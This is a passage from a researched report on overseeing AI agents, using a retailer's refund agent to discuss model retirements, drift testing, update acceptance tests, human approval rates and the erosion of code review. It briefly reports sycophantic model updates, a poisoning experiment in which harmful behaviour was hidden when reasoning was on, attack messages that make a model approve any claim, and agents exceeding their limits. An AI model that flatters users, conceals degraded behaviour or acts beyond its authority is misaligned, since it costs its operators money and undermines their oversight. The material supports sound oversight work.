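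- The vendor may retire the version. Requests then fail, or the vendor passes them to a replacement.
- The vendor may change what surrounds the model, such as its safety filters or the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before each request. A stricter filter might block a photograph of a hand cut by a broken vase, and the agent would lose the evidence for a valid claim.
- The servers may develop a fault.

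Pinning a model version protects the retailer when the vendor points an alias to a newer model, and gives it time to prepare before the vendor retires the pinned version. It offers little protection against a new filter or a faulty server.

### What vendors promise

The main vendors' notice periods in 2026 ranged from about two weeks to six months, according to documentation from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Microsoft's terms cover Foundry, its cloud service for models from OpenAI and other developers.

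| Vendor | Minimum notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, perhaps two weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Fail |
| Microsoft | 60 days for generally available models, 30 for previews | Fail or go to a replacement, depending on the type of deployment and the customer's setting |
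| Google | Two weeks for previews | Go to a newer model in several recent cases |

OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to move faster for safety, security or compliance reasons.

Sixty days' notice can be short, as Anthropic's retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows. Anthropic notified developers on 30 September 2026 and retired the model on 30 November, the Monday after Thanksgiving and one of the busiest days of the year for American online shops. Requests that name the model now return an error. Amazon sets different dates for customers who use Claude through its Bedrock service.

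A customer who gets an error at least knows that the model has gone. Google made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on 13 August 2026, at an introductory price due to last until the end of December. On 8 October it deprecated the model and began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Customers who had requested a specific, stable version by name therefore got a different one after eight weeks. Google says its stable models "usually don't change".

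Vendors' assurances that older models will remain available can also be short-lived. On 18 September, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, Google deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 2 November and began rerouting requests for them to replacements on 1 December. The replacements included changes that could break customers' software.

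For an agent that pays out money, returning an error is usually safer than switching to an untested model, because staff can handle the requests. Microsoft lets many customers upgrade when a new default version appears, upgrade only when their version retires, or opt out of automatic upgrades, in which case the deployment stops working on the retirement date. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1, a model from a later generation. The retailer should opt out, provided it has enough staff ready to take over if it misses the retirement date.

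### What studies of updates found

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known comparison of two versions of a model. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, asking whether each was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called nearly every number composite, which was right about half the time. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

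The prompt asked the models to think step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, with answers averaging 638 characters, but in June it mostly replied with a single word. When the researchers left out the instruction, its accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. Most of the fall in accuracy with the original prompt therefore came from GPT-4 no longer following an instruction that had helped it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study showed a change in the model's behaviour (what it does with the prompt it gets), not necessarily in its capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt). In the coding test, for example, the newer versions put formatting marks around their code, so it failed when the researchers ran the output unedited, even where the code itself was sound.

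The reply is right about what the study can prove, but a change in behaviour alone can still harm the retailer. If its payment software expects a bare number and the new version adds a polite sentence, refunds stop whether or not the model has become less capable. The distinction matters more for the repair, since a new prompt may restore lost behaviour but not lost capability.

*ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT for months and found that its scores changed abruptly rather than gradually. On one reading comprehension test, its score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. Performance was then fairly stable until it changed abruptly again between June and July. If changes arrive this way, an annual review could miss several of them, so the retailer needs to test the model at each update.

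These models are old, but customers still face the problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same API name, which OpenAI could redirect to newer versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

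### Detecting a change that nobody announced

A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the vendor changed anything. Kaplan recommends a *null test*, which compares two sets of answers from the same model to measure how much they differ by chance. Chen and colleagues had reported such figures for their models. Answers from the same version differed in 2.8% of cases in one comparison and 7.0% in another.

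The retailer could send the agent the same 300 old requests every week. Suppose an unchanged model gives a different decision on 3% of them, or about nine. If an unannounced update fixes 4% of cases and breaks 2%, roughly 27 decisions change, which is easy to notice. Accuracy rises by only two points, or six cases, which could easily be chance. The retailer should therefore count changed decisions as well as wrong ones.

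Kaplan also found reasons to distrust a single overall score. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, although two of the behaviours had clearly shifted. Kaplan then trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of them could reason before answering. Its behaviour became steadily worse with reasoning off as the harmful share of its training examples grew, but looked normal with reasoning on, even when three-quarters of the examples were harmful.

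Kaplan caused these changes deliberately, in small open models, so the results do not show how often vendors' updates have such effects. They do suggest that a test at one setting may be a poor guide to a model's behaviour at another. If the retailer shortens the agent's reasoning to save money, it should repeat the tests, even though the model's name has not changed.

A stricter check, described in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao and colleagues, 2024), statistically compares answers from a trusted copy of a model with answers from a vendor's API to the same prompts. It measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. A simple way to do this is to count the positions at which two texts have the same character. If answers from different sets are less alike than answers from the same set, by more than chance would explain, the API is probably not serving the same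 model. Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering Meta's open Llama models in 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's original.

*DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying which model a provider runs, explains that Gao's test needs only samples of text. A later test by Zhu and colleagues takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then checks where the API's words rank in the copy's internal word probabilities. The test needs those probabilities, so it suits only models the customer can run itself.

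Few retailers have a trusted copy of a commercial model. However, a retailer can save several answers to each test request on the day it approves a version and use them as the reference for Gao's test. A positive result would show that the answers had changed since approval, but not why they had changed or whether refund decisions had become worse.

### Two failures that vendors explained

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in standard tests and that a small group of trial users had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI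 had no release test for flattery and launched the update anyway. Before fully withdrawing it, OpenAI reduced the flattery by editing the system prompt, which changed ChatGPT's behaviour without a new model.

The tests may have measured what they covered well, but they left out the behaviour that went wrong. Users' approval was misleading because people often like being agreed with. A refund agent with the same fault would please customers but cost the retailer money. To check for this, the retailer could take 100 claims that the agent rightly refused, add a message in which the customer insists without offering new evidence, and count how often each version approves the refund. It should also let an experienced reviewer delay an update that merely seems wrong until someone has found out why.

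Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults that occurred without a new model. In August, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load. On other servers, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third fault, in a compiler, disrupted how the software picked the next word.

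Customers who had pinned a version got worse answers even though they were using the correct version name. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had missed the problem users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also varied between platforms, which made the reports look inconsistent.

At a rate of 0.8%, the first fault would affect about 80 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly requests. In a weekly test of 300, it would affect two or three, and perhaps none of those would get a wrong decision. Repeated tests can therefore catch a replaced model but will probably miss a fault this rare, so the retailer also needs random audits and a way for reviewers to report odd cases. Both companies published these accounts after users complained. Failures that nobody noticed would not appear in them, so the accounts can't be used to estimate how common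 the problem is.

### Negative flips and the reviewer's habits

Average accuracy does not show negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong. When a person checks the model's work, these flips can make an update harmful even if the model makes fewer mistakes overall.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that people who work with an AI system learn where it tends to fail. In their experiment, participants could accept an AI's recommendation or decide for themselves, and gradually learned when to trust it. The researchers then replaced the AI with a more accurate one. The human-AI team's performance fell when the new version made mistakes in cases where people had learned to trust the old one.

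After a model update, an agent can make fewer errors while more of them get past reviewers. In an invented example, the old agent gets ten of 100 refund proposals wrong, eight of them claims about broken electronics. Reviewers know this weakness and catch 90% of the electronics errors but only 20% of the others, so 2.4 errors get through on average. The new agent gets seven wrong, only one of them about electronics. Until the reviewers change their habits, an average of 4.9 errors get through, about twice as many as before.

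Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's *compatibility*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. They also retrained models with an extra penalty for new errors, which often made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy. The retailer can't retrain a vendor's model, but it can show reviewers examples of the new version's typical mistakes before they start checking its proposals.

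### An acceptance test on 1,000 refunds

Suppose the retailer runs the old and new versions on 1,000 past requests with known right answers. In 900 of them, the customer asked for up to $200. The other 100 were for more than $200 and up to $2,000, the highest tier the agent handles, where it drafts proposals for a reviewer.

| | All requests | Up to $200 | Above $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
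| Old version right | 920 | 830 | 90 |
| New version right | 940 | 860 | 80 |
| Fixed by the new version | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Broken by the new version | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Exact *p*-value | 0.013 | below 0.0001 | 0.013 |

The *p*-values come from McNemar's exact test, which ignores the cases that both versions got right or both got wrong. If the versions were equally good, the update would be as likely to fix each remaining case as to break it. Overall, 60 cases changed, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20, in either direction, would be about 1.3%.

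In the upper tier, 14 cases changed and only two were fixed. The chance of two or fewer heads in 14 tosses of a fair coin is (1 + 14 + 91)/2¹⁴, or about 0.65%. Doubling it to include equally uneven results in the other direction gives 1.3% again.

The evidence that the new version is better overall is thus about as strong as the evidence that it is worse on the larger refunds. It is 98% compatible with the old version overall (900 of 920), but only 87% compatible in the upper tier (78 of 90). The retailer should therefore decide tier by tier, accepting the update for requests up to $200 and rejecting it for larger ones. A manager who looked only at the first column would approve it everywhere.

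If the retailer compares 20 groups of customers and products after the test, it should expect one to have a *p*-value below 0.05 by chance, so it has to choose the tiers beforehand. A serious fault in a small group may not reach statistical significance. If five of 100 high-tier cases break and none is fixed, the *p*-value is 0.06, but a sensible approver would still look at all five. For the highest tier, the retailer could limit how many cases the new version may break and treat the *p*-value as extra information.

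The "right answers" can also favour the old version. If the retailer takes them from recorded outcomes, many will be proposals by the old agent that a reviewer approved without much thought. When one of those proposals was wrong and the new version corrects it, the test will count the correction as an error. The retailer can avoid this by using answers from blind audits.

### From the test to full release

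The test is one step in a longer procedure:

1. **Pin the current version.** The retailer turns off automatic upgrades and records the exact version, prompt and settings.
2. **Replay past cases.** Both versions decide the same requests, with a simulated payment function so that no money moves. The new version may ask for records that the old one never opened, so stored logs are not enough. The simulation must be able to supply them.
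3. **Recalibrate the threshold.** The new version's scores may not be calibrated, so the retailer checks them against the known answers from the replay and moves the threshold if necessary.
4. **Run both in parallel.** The new version receives live requests, but only the old version's decisions take effect. This tests it on this month's customers and on the real systems' speed and formats.
5. **Release to a small share.** Software assigns 5% of customers at random to the new version, starting with the lowest tier.
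6. **Keep a way back.** The old version stays ready until the new one has worked well for several weeks. Microsoft allows customers to switch back until the old version's retirement date.

The retailer may have to accept some randomness in the replay. Chen and colleagues reduced it by setting the models' *temperature*, which controls how much answers vary, to 0.1. Anthropic no longer accepts this setting for its current models, and Google has deprecated it. The retailer should therefore run each failed case several times before concluding that the update caused the failure. It should also keep the test cases on its own systems, because vendors retire testing tools too. OpenAI made its evaluation platform read-only ahead of a planned shutdown on 30 November 2026.

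The parallel run can reveal faults that an accuracy figure does not show. According to news.baeke.info (2026), which summarises Microsoft's migration advice, a replacement model may drop fields from structured output or call its tools in a different order without causing a crash. A different order can matter a great deal for a refund agent, which might then pay before it checks the delivery record.

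At the 5% stage, the new version would decide about 350 of the agent's 7,000 monthly requests. Auditing all of them would cost $2,100 and find, on average, about 3.5 errors if the version's error rate is 1% and about 10.5 if it is 3%. If the retailer stops the trial at eight errors, it would mistakenly stop a version with a 1% rate about 3% of the time and correctly stop one with a 3% rate about 82% of the time. A shorter or smaller trial would cost less but would often miss such a difference.

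The replay and recalibration take two weeks, the parallel run two and the limited release four, for a total of eight weeks. With the 61 days' notice that Anthropic gave for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the retailer would have five days left to return to the old version. It should therefore start testing when a replacement becomes available rather than wait for the retirement notice. For a model such as Gemini 3.7 Flash, the procedure would have taken as long as the entire period in which the model was available under its own name.

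### When the vendor promises nothing

A large customer can negotiate terms. The most useful ones for the retailer would be these:

- a version that stays fixed for at least a year, with no rerouting unless the customer agrees;
- at least 90 days in which the old and new versions are both available;
- advance notice of changes to filters and system prompts, except in urgent security cases;
- the exact version in every response, so that the retailer can log it;
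- a report of any fault, with times, so that the retailer can find and review the refunds it may have affected.

Banks have an extra reason to ask for contract terms on model updates, since supervisors in the United States and Singapore expect them to manage the risks of models they buy. These terms are more useful the earlier they require the vendor to tell the customer about a change and the longer they give the customer to respond, though they can't rule out faults.

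Small customers usually have to accept standard terms, and some buy a finished product, such as a customer-service package, from a supplier that doesn't disclose which model it uses. In that position, the retailer should assume that the model may change on any day. It can run its 300 fixed requests daily and have software switch the agent from deciding to proposing if far more answers change than usual. It can also lower the limit for automatic refunds, because a payment system that blocks anything above $20 will do so whichever model sends the request.

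The retailer could also run an open model on its own servers, where nobody else can replace it, but would then have to fix security flaws and server faults itself. Renting an open model from a hosting company gives less certainty, as Gao's results for Llama show.

### The cost of staying on an old version

Refusing an update also has a cost. In the lower tier of the acceptance test, the new version makes 30 fewer errors in 900 requests. At $60 per error, that saves up to $1,800, though the actual saving is smaller because reviewers decide some of those requests anyway. In the upper tier, the new version makes ten more errors. If reviewers miss 40% of wrong proposals, four get through and cost $3,600 at $900 each. Switching both tiers therefore loses at least $1,800 per 1,000 requests, while keeping the old version in both gives up the lower-tier saving. Using the new version only in the lower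 tier keeps that saving and avoids the extra upper-tier errors.

Running two versions requires two sets of tests and two thresholds, and reviewers who see both versions' work have to learn two patterns of mistakes. The arrangement is also temporary, because Microsoft normally retires a generally available model 18 months after launch and grants no extensions. OpenAI may in some cases sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Before the old version is retired, the retailer has to find a prompt that repairs the upper tier, choose another model for it, or have people prepare those decisions.

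An old version can also become less safe without changing, because attackers have more time to find messages that exploit it. If someone discovers a message that makes the old version approve any damage claim, last year's acceptance test no longer supports keeping it. The retailer would then have good reason to switch to the new version sooner, with a low refund limit until testing is complete.

Postponing updates also makes each one larger. A customer who skips three versions faces all their changes at once and will find it harder to tell which change broke a case. Testing every release is expensive, but a retailer that replays its 1,000 cases on each new version, even when it doesn't plan to switch, will know before the next retirement notice which tiers need work.

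## What usage data, interviews and surveys show about practice

Even if a retailer requires staff to approve its AI's refund decisions and tests every model update, reviewers may still click "approve" without reading. Researchers can study what people do by analysing AI product logs, interviewing managers or sending out questionnaires. The most detailed logs come from programming, where people adopted agents early and can often check the work by running it. Refund decisions are harder to check, so findings from programming may not apply to the retailer's reviewers.

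### How users loosen their own controls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked the user before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

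Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but interruptions could also rise while people step in less often overall. Suppose a user refuses a proposed action in 8% of turns and interrupts in another 5%. After turning approvals off, the user can no longer refuse actions and interrupts in 9% of turns. Interruptions have nearly doubled, but the share of turns in which the user steps in has fallen from 13% to 9%.

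Anthropic also points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that some people were simply changing a default they disliked. Heavy users may have differed from other users from the start. The data on experience cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February 2026 had averaged about five a day.

Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests better models were not the only cause. A retailer that reviews its agent only when the model changes could miss this kind of growth.

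Among Anthropic's other customers, people were involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. A policy that assumes people supervise harder work more may therefore be wrong, though complex tasks are not always risky. Anthropic's own model made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower.

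In newer figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. The two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance, since users may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach. Still, people do push back when they see a whole plan. The retailer could therefore ask a supervisor to do a weekly review of the agent's most common reasons for refusal. "Customer signed for the parcel" would look more doubtful as a reason for 38 refusals than for one.

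By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for permission, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python to run. Anthropic considers this practically the same as allowing every command, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

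In August, Anthropic made automated approval the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. A model now checks each action, blocks those it classifies as dangerous and lets the rest proceed. Large corporate customers still had to switch it on themselves, but Anthropic planned to change their default too. An update like this can move a decision right from a person to a model even when the agent's own model stays the same. If a company's policy requires a developer to approve every command, its administrator should lock the approval setting centrally, which Claude Code allows.

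To support the change, Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions, so it can't show how often either mode leads to harm.

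Anthropic has records that outsiders lack, and some of its figures are unflattering. But it sells the agent and uses the February findings to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action. Its data are good evidence of what users clicked, but much weaker evidence of whether they made the right decision.

### Earned trust or scope creep?

A 97% approval rate can occur with very different numbers of missed errors. If an agent gets 3% of its proposals wrong and the reviewer rejects exactly those, no errors get through. If another agent gets 10% wrong and its reviewer catches only three in ten of those errors, the approval rate is the same, but 7% of all proposals are approved errors. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, which suggests that habit explains part of the company's 97% approval rate.

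The retailer would need other records to tell whether wider automatic approval was justified:

| Record | Pattern that suggests earned trust | Pattern that suggests scope creep |
|---|---|---|
| Blind audits of automatically approved actions | Error rate stays low as approval widens | Error rate rises, or nobody measures it |
| Types of action approved | People had already checked many of the same type | New types that nobody had checked |
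| Timing of the change | After a long run of correct decisions | After a deadline or a backlog |
| Planted errors | Reviewers still catch them | Reviewers catch fewer each month |
| Approval of the change | The owner recorded a reason | A user changed a setting |

The last row is separate from the others because an agent can deserve more freedom and still receive it without proper approval. A programmer has the right to loosen the controls on a private project, but an employee who does the same on a company's payment software may be changing a scope that only the owner is entitled to change. Anthropic's figures on automatic approval cover all interactive use of Claude Code, so they mix the two situations.

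Data from Anthropic's own staff come closest to showing that people trust an agent more because it performs better. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, so a blind check by people would be stronger evidence.

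### When output grows faster than review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of *pull requests*. These are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

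Output per developer roughly doubled by April 2026, and the total number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
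| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

If the "before" figures also describe early 2025, about 110 of every 1,000 pull requests then had no human review. By the end of the period, those 1,000 had grown to 3,100, of which about 990 had no human review, nine times as many. Reduced effort by reviewers doesn't fully explain the increase, because the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and silently approved about twice as many as before. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since the reviewer may have had good reason not to comment.

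These measures showed no sharp drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the measures miss defects that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain later. They also don't measure whether automated review was as good as the human review it replaced.

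This is stronger evidence than a vendor's account of its own product, because the company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, and none of its employees was an author. But it covers only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and a public target. The changes in review are simple trends over time, so they can't show how much AI contributed compared with the target or other changes at the company.

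He et al. recommend setting targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. The software company StrongDM made that choice explicitly. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes its instructions to agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The rule may be unwise, but employees can identify it and object, which is harder when people gradually stop reviewing code because their workload is growing.

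Adding automated review may not make people's review load much easier to manage. *Level Up!* also reports on 24 interviews with developers who had a heavy review load, and on a wider survey. Developers found AI review useful, but those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up.

Public projects show a less uniform decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate for those with signs was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors may account for much of it. For a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI can't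 be the only cause of the difference.

### How executives divide decisions

Logs record what people did but rarely why a company allowed it. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The researchers, most of them at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, used the interviews to develop the "AI Decision Matrix", which sorts decisions by *ambiguity* (how clearly the data determine the answer) and *risk* (how serious a mistake would be and how hard it would be to reverse). The matrix then allocates three activities: defining the decision, acting on it, and learning from the result. The main example is One NZ, a telecommunications company in New Zealand with more than 50 agents.

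| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Allocation | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts and learns within rules set beforehand; a process owner watches for patterns | Choosing customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | Leaders set limits; people monitor the AI and handle exceptions; a risk owner can change it | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI define the task together; people monitor the work and learn from it | Drafting campaign ideas |
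| Strategic | High | High | Executives define the problem and own the lessons; AI supports the work | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

The matrix's two dimensions, ambiguity and risk, roughly match two quantities in the cost rule. The agent is more likely to be right when ambiguity is low, and a mistake costs more when risk is high. The matrix leaves out the cost of a review and the reviewer's error rate, so it can't show when paying a person to check is worthwhile. It also suits broad types of decision better than individual cases. For example, a disputed $1,500 refund is ambiguous and expensive for a retailer, but it needs a good reviewer rather than an executive sponsor.

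At One NZ, these allocations can shift. Marketing staff check the groups of customers that an agent selects, but they may give it more autonomy as they gain confidence. They are also developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. The researchers describe this as a move from exploratory to strategic decisions that raises new questions about governance. The network is supposed to be under human leadership, but the company has gradually added more automation that responds to results without waiting for a person. Each step may be justified, but the briefing gives no error rate or other measured limit that an agent had to meet before each step.

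One NZ requires every agent to have a named business owner and new agents to start with small groups of customers. Its leaders also decided that agents must never give a customer a wrong price. No sample of answers can prove that an agent meets this standard, so it would be safer for ordinary software to fetch the price and block any answer that differs.

Executives know what they intended and which limits they set, but they may not know how their staff use an agent day to day. One NZ also approved some of the material about itself, and the research centre's funders include companies that sell AI consulting, such as PwC and Cognizant. The matrix may still be sound, but interviews with executives do not test whether it improves outcomes. A test would compare error rates, costs and complaints in similar departments with and without the matrix.

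### What imagined failures can show

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, looked for risks that companies might not have noticed yet. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong if an agent helped with each task or took it over. Forty-five workers gave 450 ratings of scenarios from their own occupations, with an average plausibility of 4.03 out of 5. Workers in the same occupation rated the same ten scenarios, so the ratings covered only about 100 different ones.

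Wrong actions by agents were the largest category, at 30.6% of scenarios. In more than two-thirds of these, the agent was assisting a person. Typically, it misread a situation or gave bad advice, and the person acted on it. Only 0.7% of all scenarios involved invented facts. Another 21.3% described workers losing skills, most often the habit of questioning and checking the agent's output. The researchers conclude that the most frequent and severe risks cluster where people interpret and act on that output.

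That conclusion is plausible because it agrees with the experiments on automation bias, but the scenarios are weak evidence for it. The prompt included an instruction to consider how people interact with agents, so it is unsurprising that many answers did. The same model also rated how severe each scenario was. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages describe only their collection of scenarios and are not estimates of how often these failures occur at work.

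The retailer can still use such scenarios to decide what to test. For example, if a scenario describes a reviewer who accepts a refusal because the agent sounds certain, the retailer could plant a confident but mistaken refusal among real proposals. It should not use the 30.6% and 21.3% figures to divide its safety budget.

### Survey and cost figures

TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* reports that 21% of respondents to a 2026 Deloitte survey said they had a mature model for governing AI agents, while 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years. The article doesn't give the sample or the wording of the questions. "Mature" could mean a tested off-switch and regular audits, or a committee and a policy document. Respondents were judging their own organisations, and Deloitte sells advice to companies that think their governance is inadequate. The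 21% therefore reflects respondents' confidence in their own governance, and it doesn't establish that the other 79% lack effective controls.

In the article's interviews, Babak Hodjat, the chief AI officer of Cognizant, said that a person must sign off on transactions that some of the company's agents initiate, but that the company wants to delegate more "as we trust the system more". Dan Leiva, who runs an advisory firm, argued that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent without being penalised for it. Both men work for companies that sell AI services or advice. Hodjat's account resembles the gradual loosening at One NZ, but neither source specifies what evidence a particular agent must produce before people trust it more.

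In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the costs that varied with use for one AI customer-service agent in banking. *Tokens*, the units of text by which suppliers charge for models, made up 20–25%. The article does not say how McKinsey defined oversight or measured its cost. McKinsey also sells advice on automating banks, and claims in *The AI-powered bank* that well-integrated AI can reduce quality assurance costs by 20–30%.

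Even if the estimate is accurate, oversight's large share of the cost doesn't mean that it is excessive. Suppose oversight costs 75 cents of every dollar and tokens cost 20 cents. If token prices halve, oversight rises to 83% of the total even though the amount of oversight stays the same. For the retailer, a $6 review and 50 cents of model use would make the review 92% of the cost of handling a request. Under the cost rule, that review can still be worth buying for a $200 refund.

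The figure helps explain why companies loosen controls. With the same costs, halving oversight saves 37.5 cents per dollar, while halving token use saves 10 cents. A manager looking for savings will probably start by cutting reviewers, and the savings will appear in the accounts sooner than the cost of the errors those reviewers would have caught.

### Missing data on overrides, appeals and thresholds

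Anthropic's 3% rejection rate for single actions is the closest of these figures to an override rate, but it doesn't show how many of the rejected actions were wrong. None of these studies or surveys reports how often customers successfully appealed, or how often organisations raised or lowered a threshold. Companies may keep such records privately. The figures they publish may also be selective, since Anthropic released its approval rate while explaining why it was replacing manual approval.

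Without these data, claims about good practice rest mainly on reasoning, rules and experiments. A named owner, a right of appeal and a cumulative limit on threshold changes are sensible precautions, but this research does not show how many errors they prevent in ordinary organisations. The MongoDB executive also accepts that the industry needs evidence on where human intervention catches serious problems and where it only adds delay.

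Appeal counts alone would not show how many refusals were wrong. If the retailer's agent refuses 1,000 requests, 100 customers appeal, and 25 appeals rightly succeed, at least 2.5% of the refusals were wrong. If the customers who didn't appeal had equally good cases, the rate would be 25%. The retailer can narrow this range by having people review a random sample of the 900 uncontested refusals.

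A log of threshold changes and the reasons for them would be easier to interpret and would take little effort to keep. Suppose the retailer made 12 changes in a year, of which 11 gave the agent more freedom. If it recorded a long queue as the reason for nine of those 11 and audit results for only two, it has been setting its threshold by workload. If the reason for most of them was an audit with a low error rate, and the retailer raised the threshold again after a bad audit, its trust in the agent is probably justified.

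## Case reports of automation that exceeded or outgrew its limits

Companies rarely publish their reasons for changing an automated system's limits. But after a crash, a large trading loss or a lawsuit, investigators can demand the documents and reconstruct what the organisation had approved, what changed and who might have stopped it.

Some of the best-documented cases involve no AI. Boeing's flight software, Knight Capital's trading router and the Australian government's Robodebt scheme all followed fixed rules, and the health insurer Cigna says the same of its claims tool. These cases are still relevant because the failures concerned what a system could do, who had to approve a change and who could switch it off. For example, a payment system should reject an unapproved $900 refund whether a formula or a language model requests it. But cases involving fixed rules can't show how a model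 goes beyond its instructions in ways nobody planned. Replit's coding agent and the agents OpenAI tested in 2026 are better examples of that.

### Boeing's MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. The position of the engines tended to push the plane's nose up, which can cause a stall (AirlineGeeks, *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*). MCAS pushed the nose back down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

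MCAS was originally designed to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. It worked only at high speed, and only when readings of both the airflow and the force of the manoeuvre triggered it. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. Boeing also removed the safeguard of requiring both readings, so a single airflow sensor could trigger it.

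The limit also applied to each activation separately, so if the pilots only partly corrected the first movement, MCAS could start again seconds later from a worse position. A refund limit that applies per request has the same weakness.

Boeing did not fully reassess the hazard after the change. It assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds. But Boeing pilots had already taken more than 10 seconds in at least one simulator session in 2012, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Boeing had used the simulator tests to help justify how it classified the hazard.

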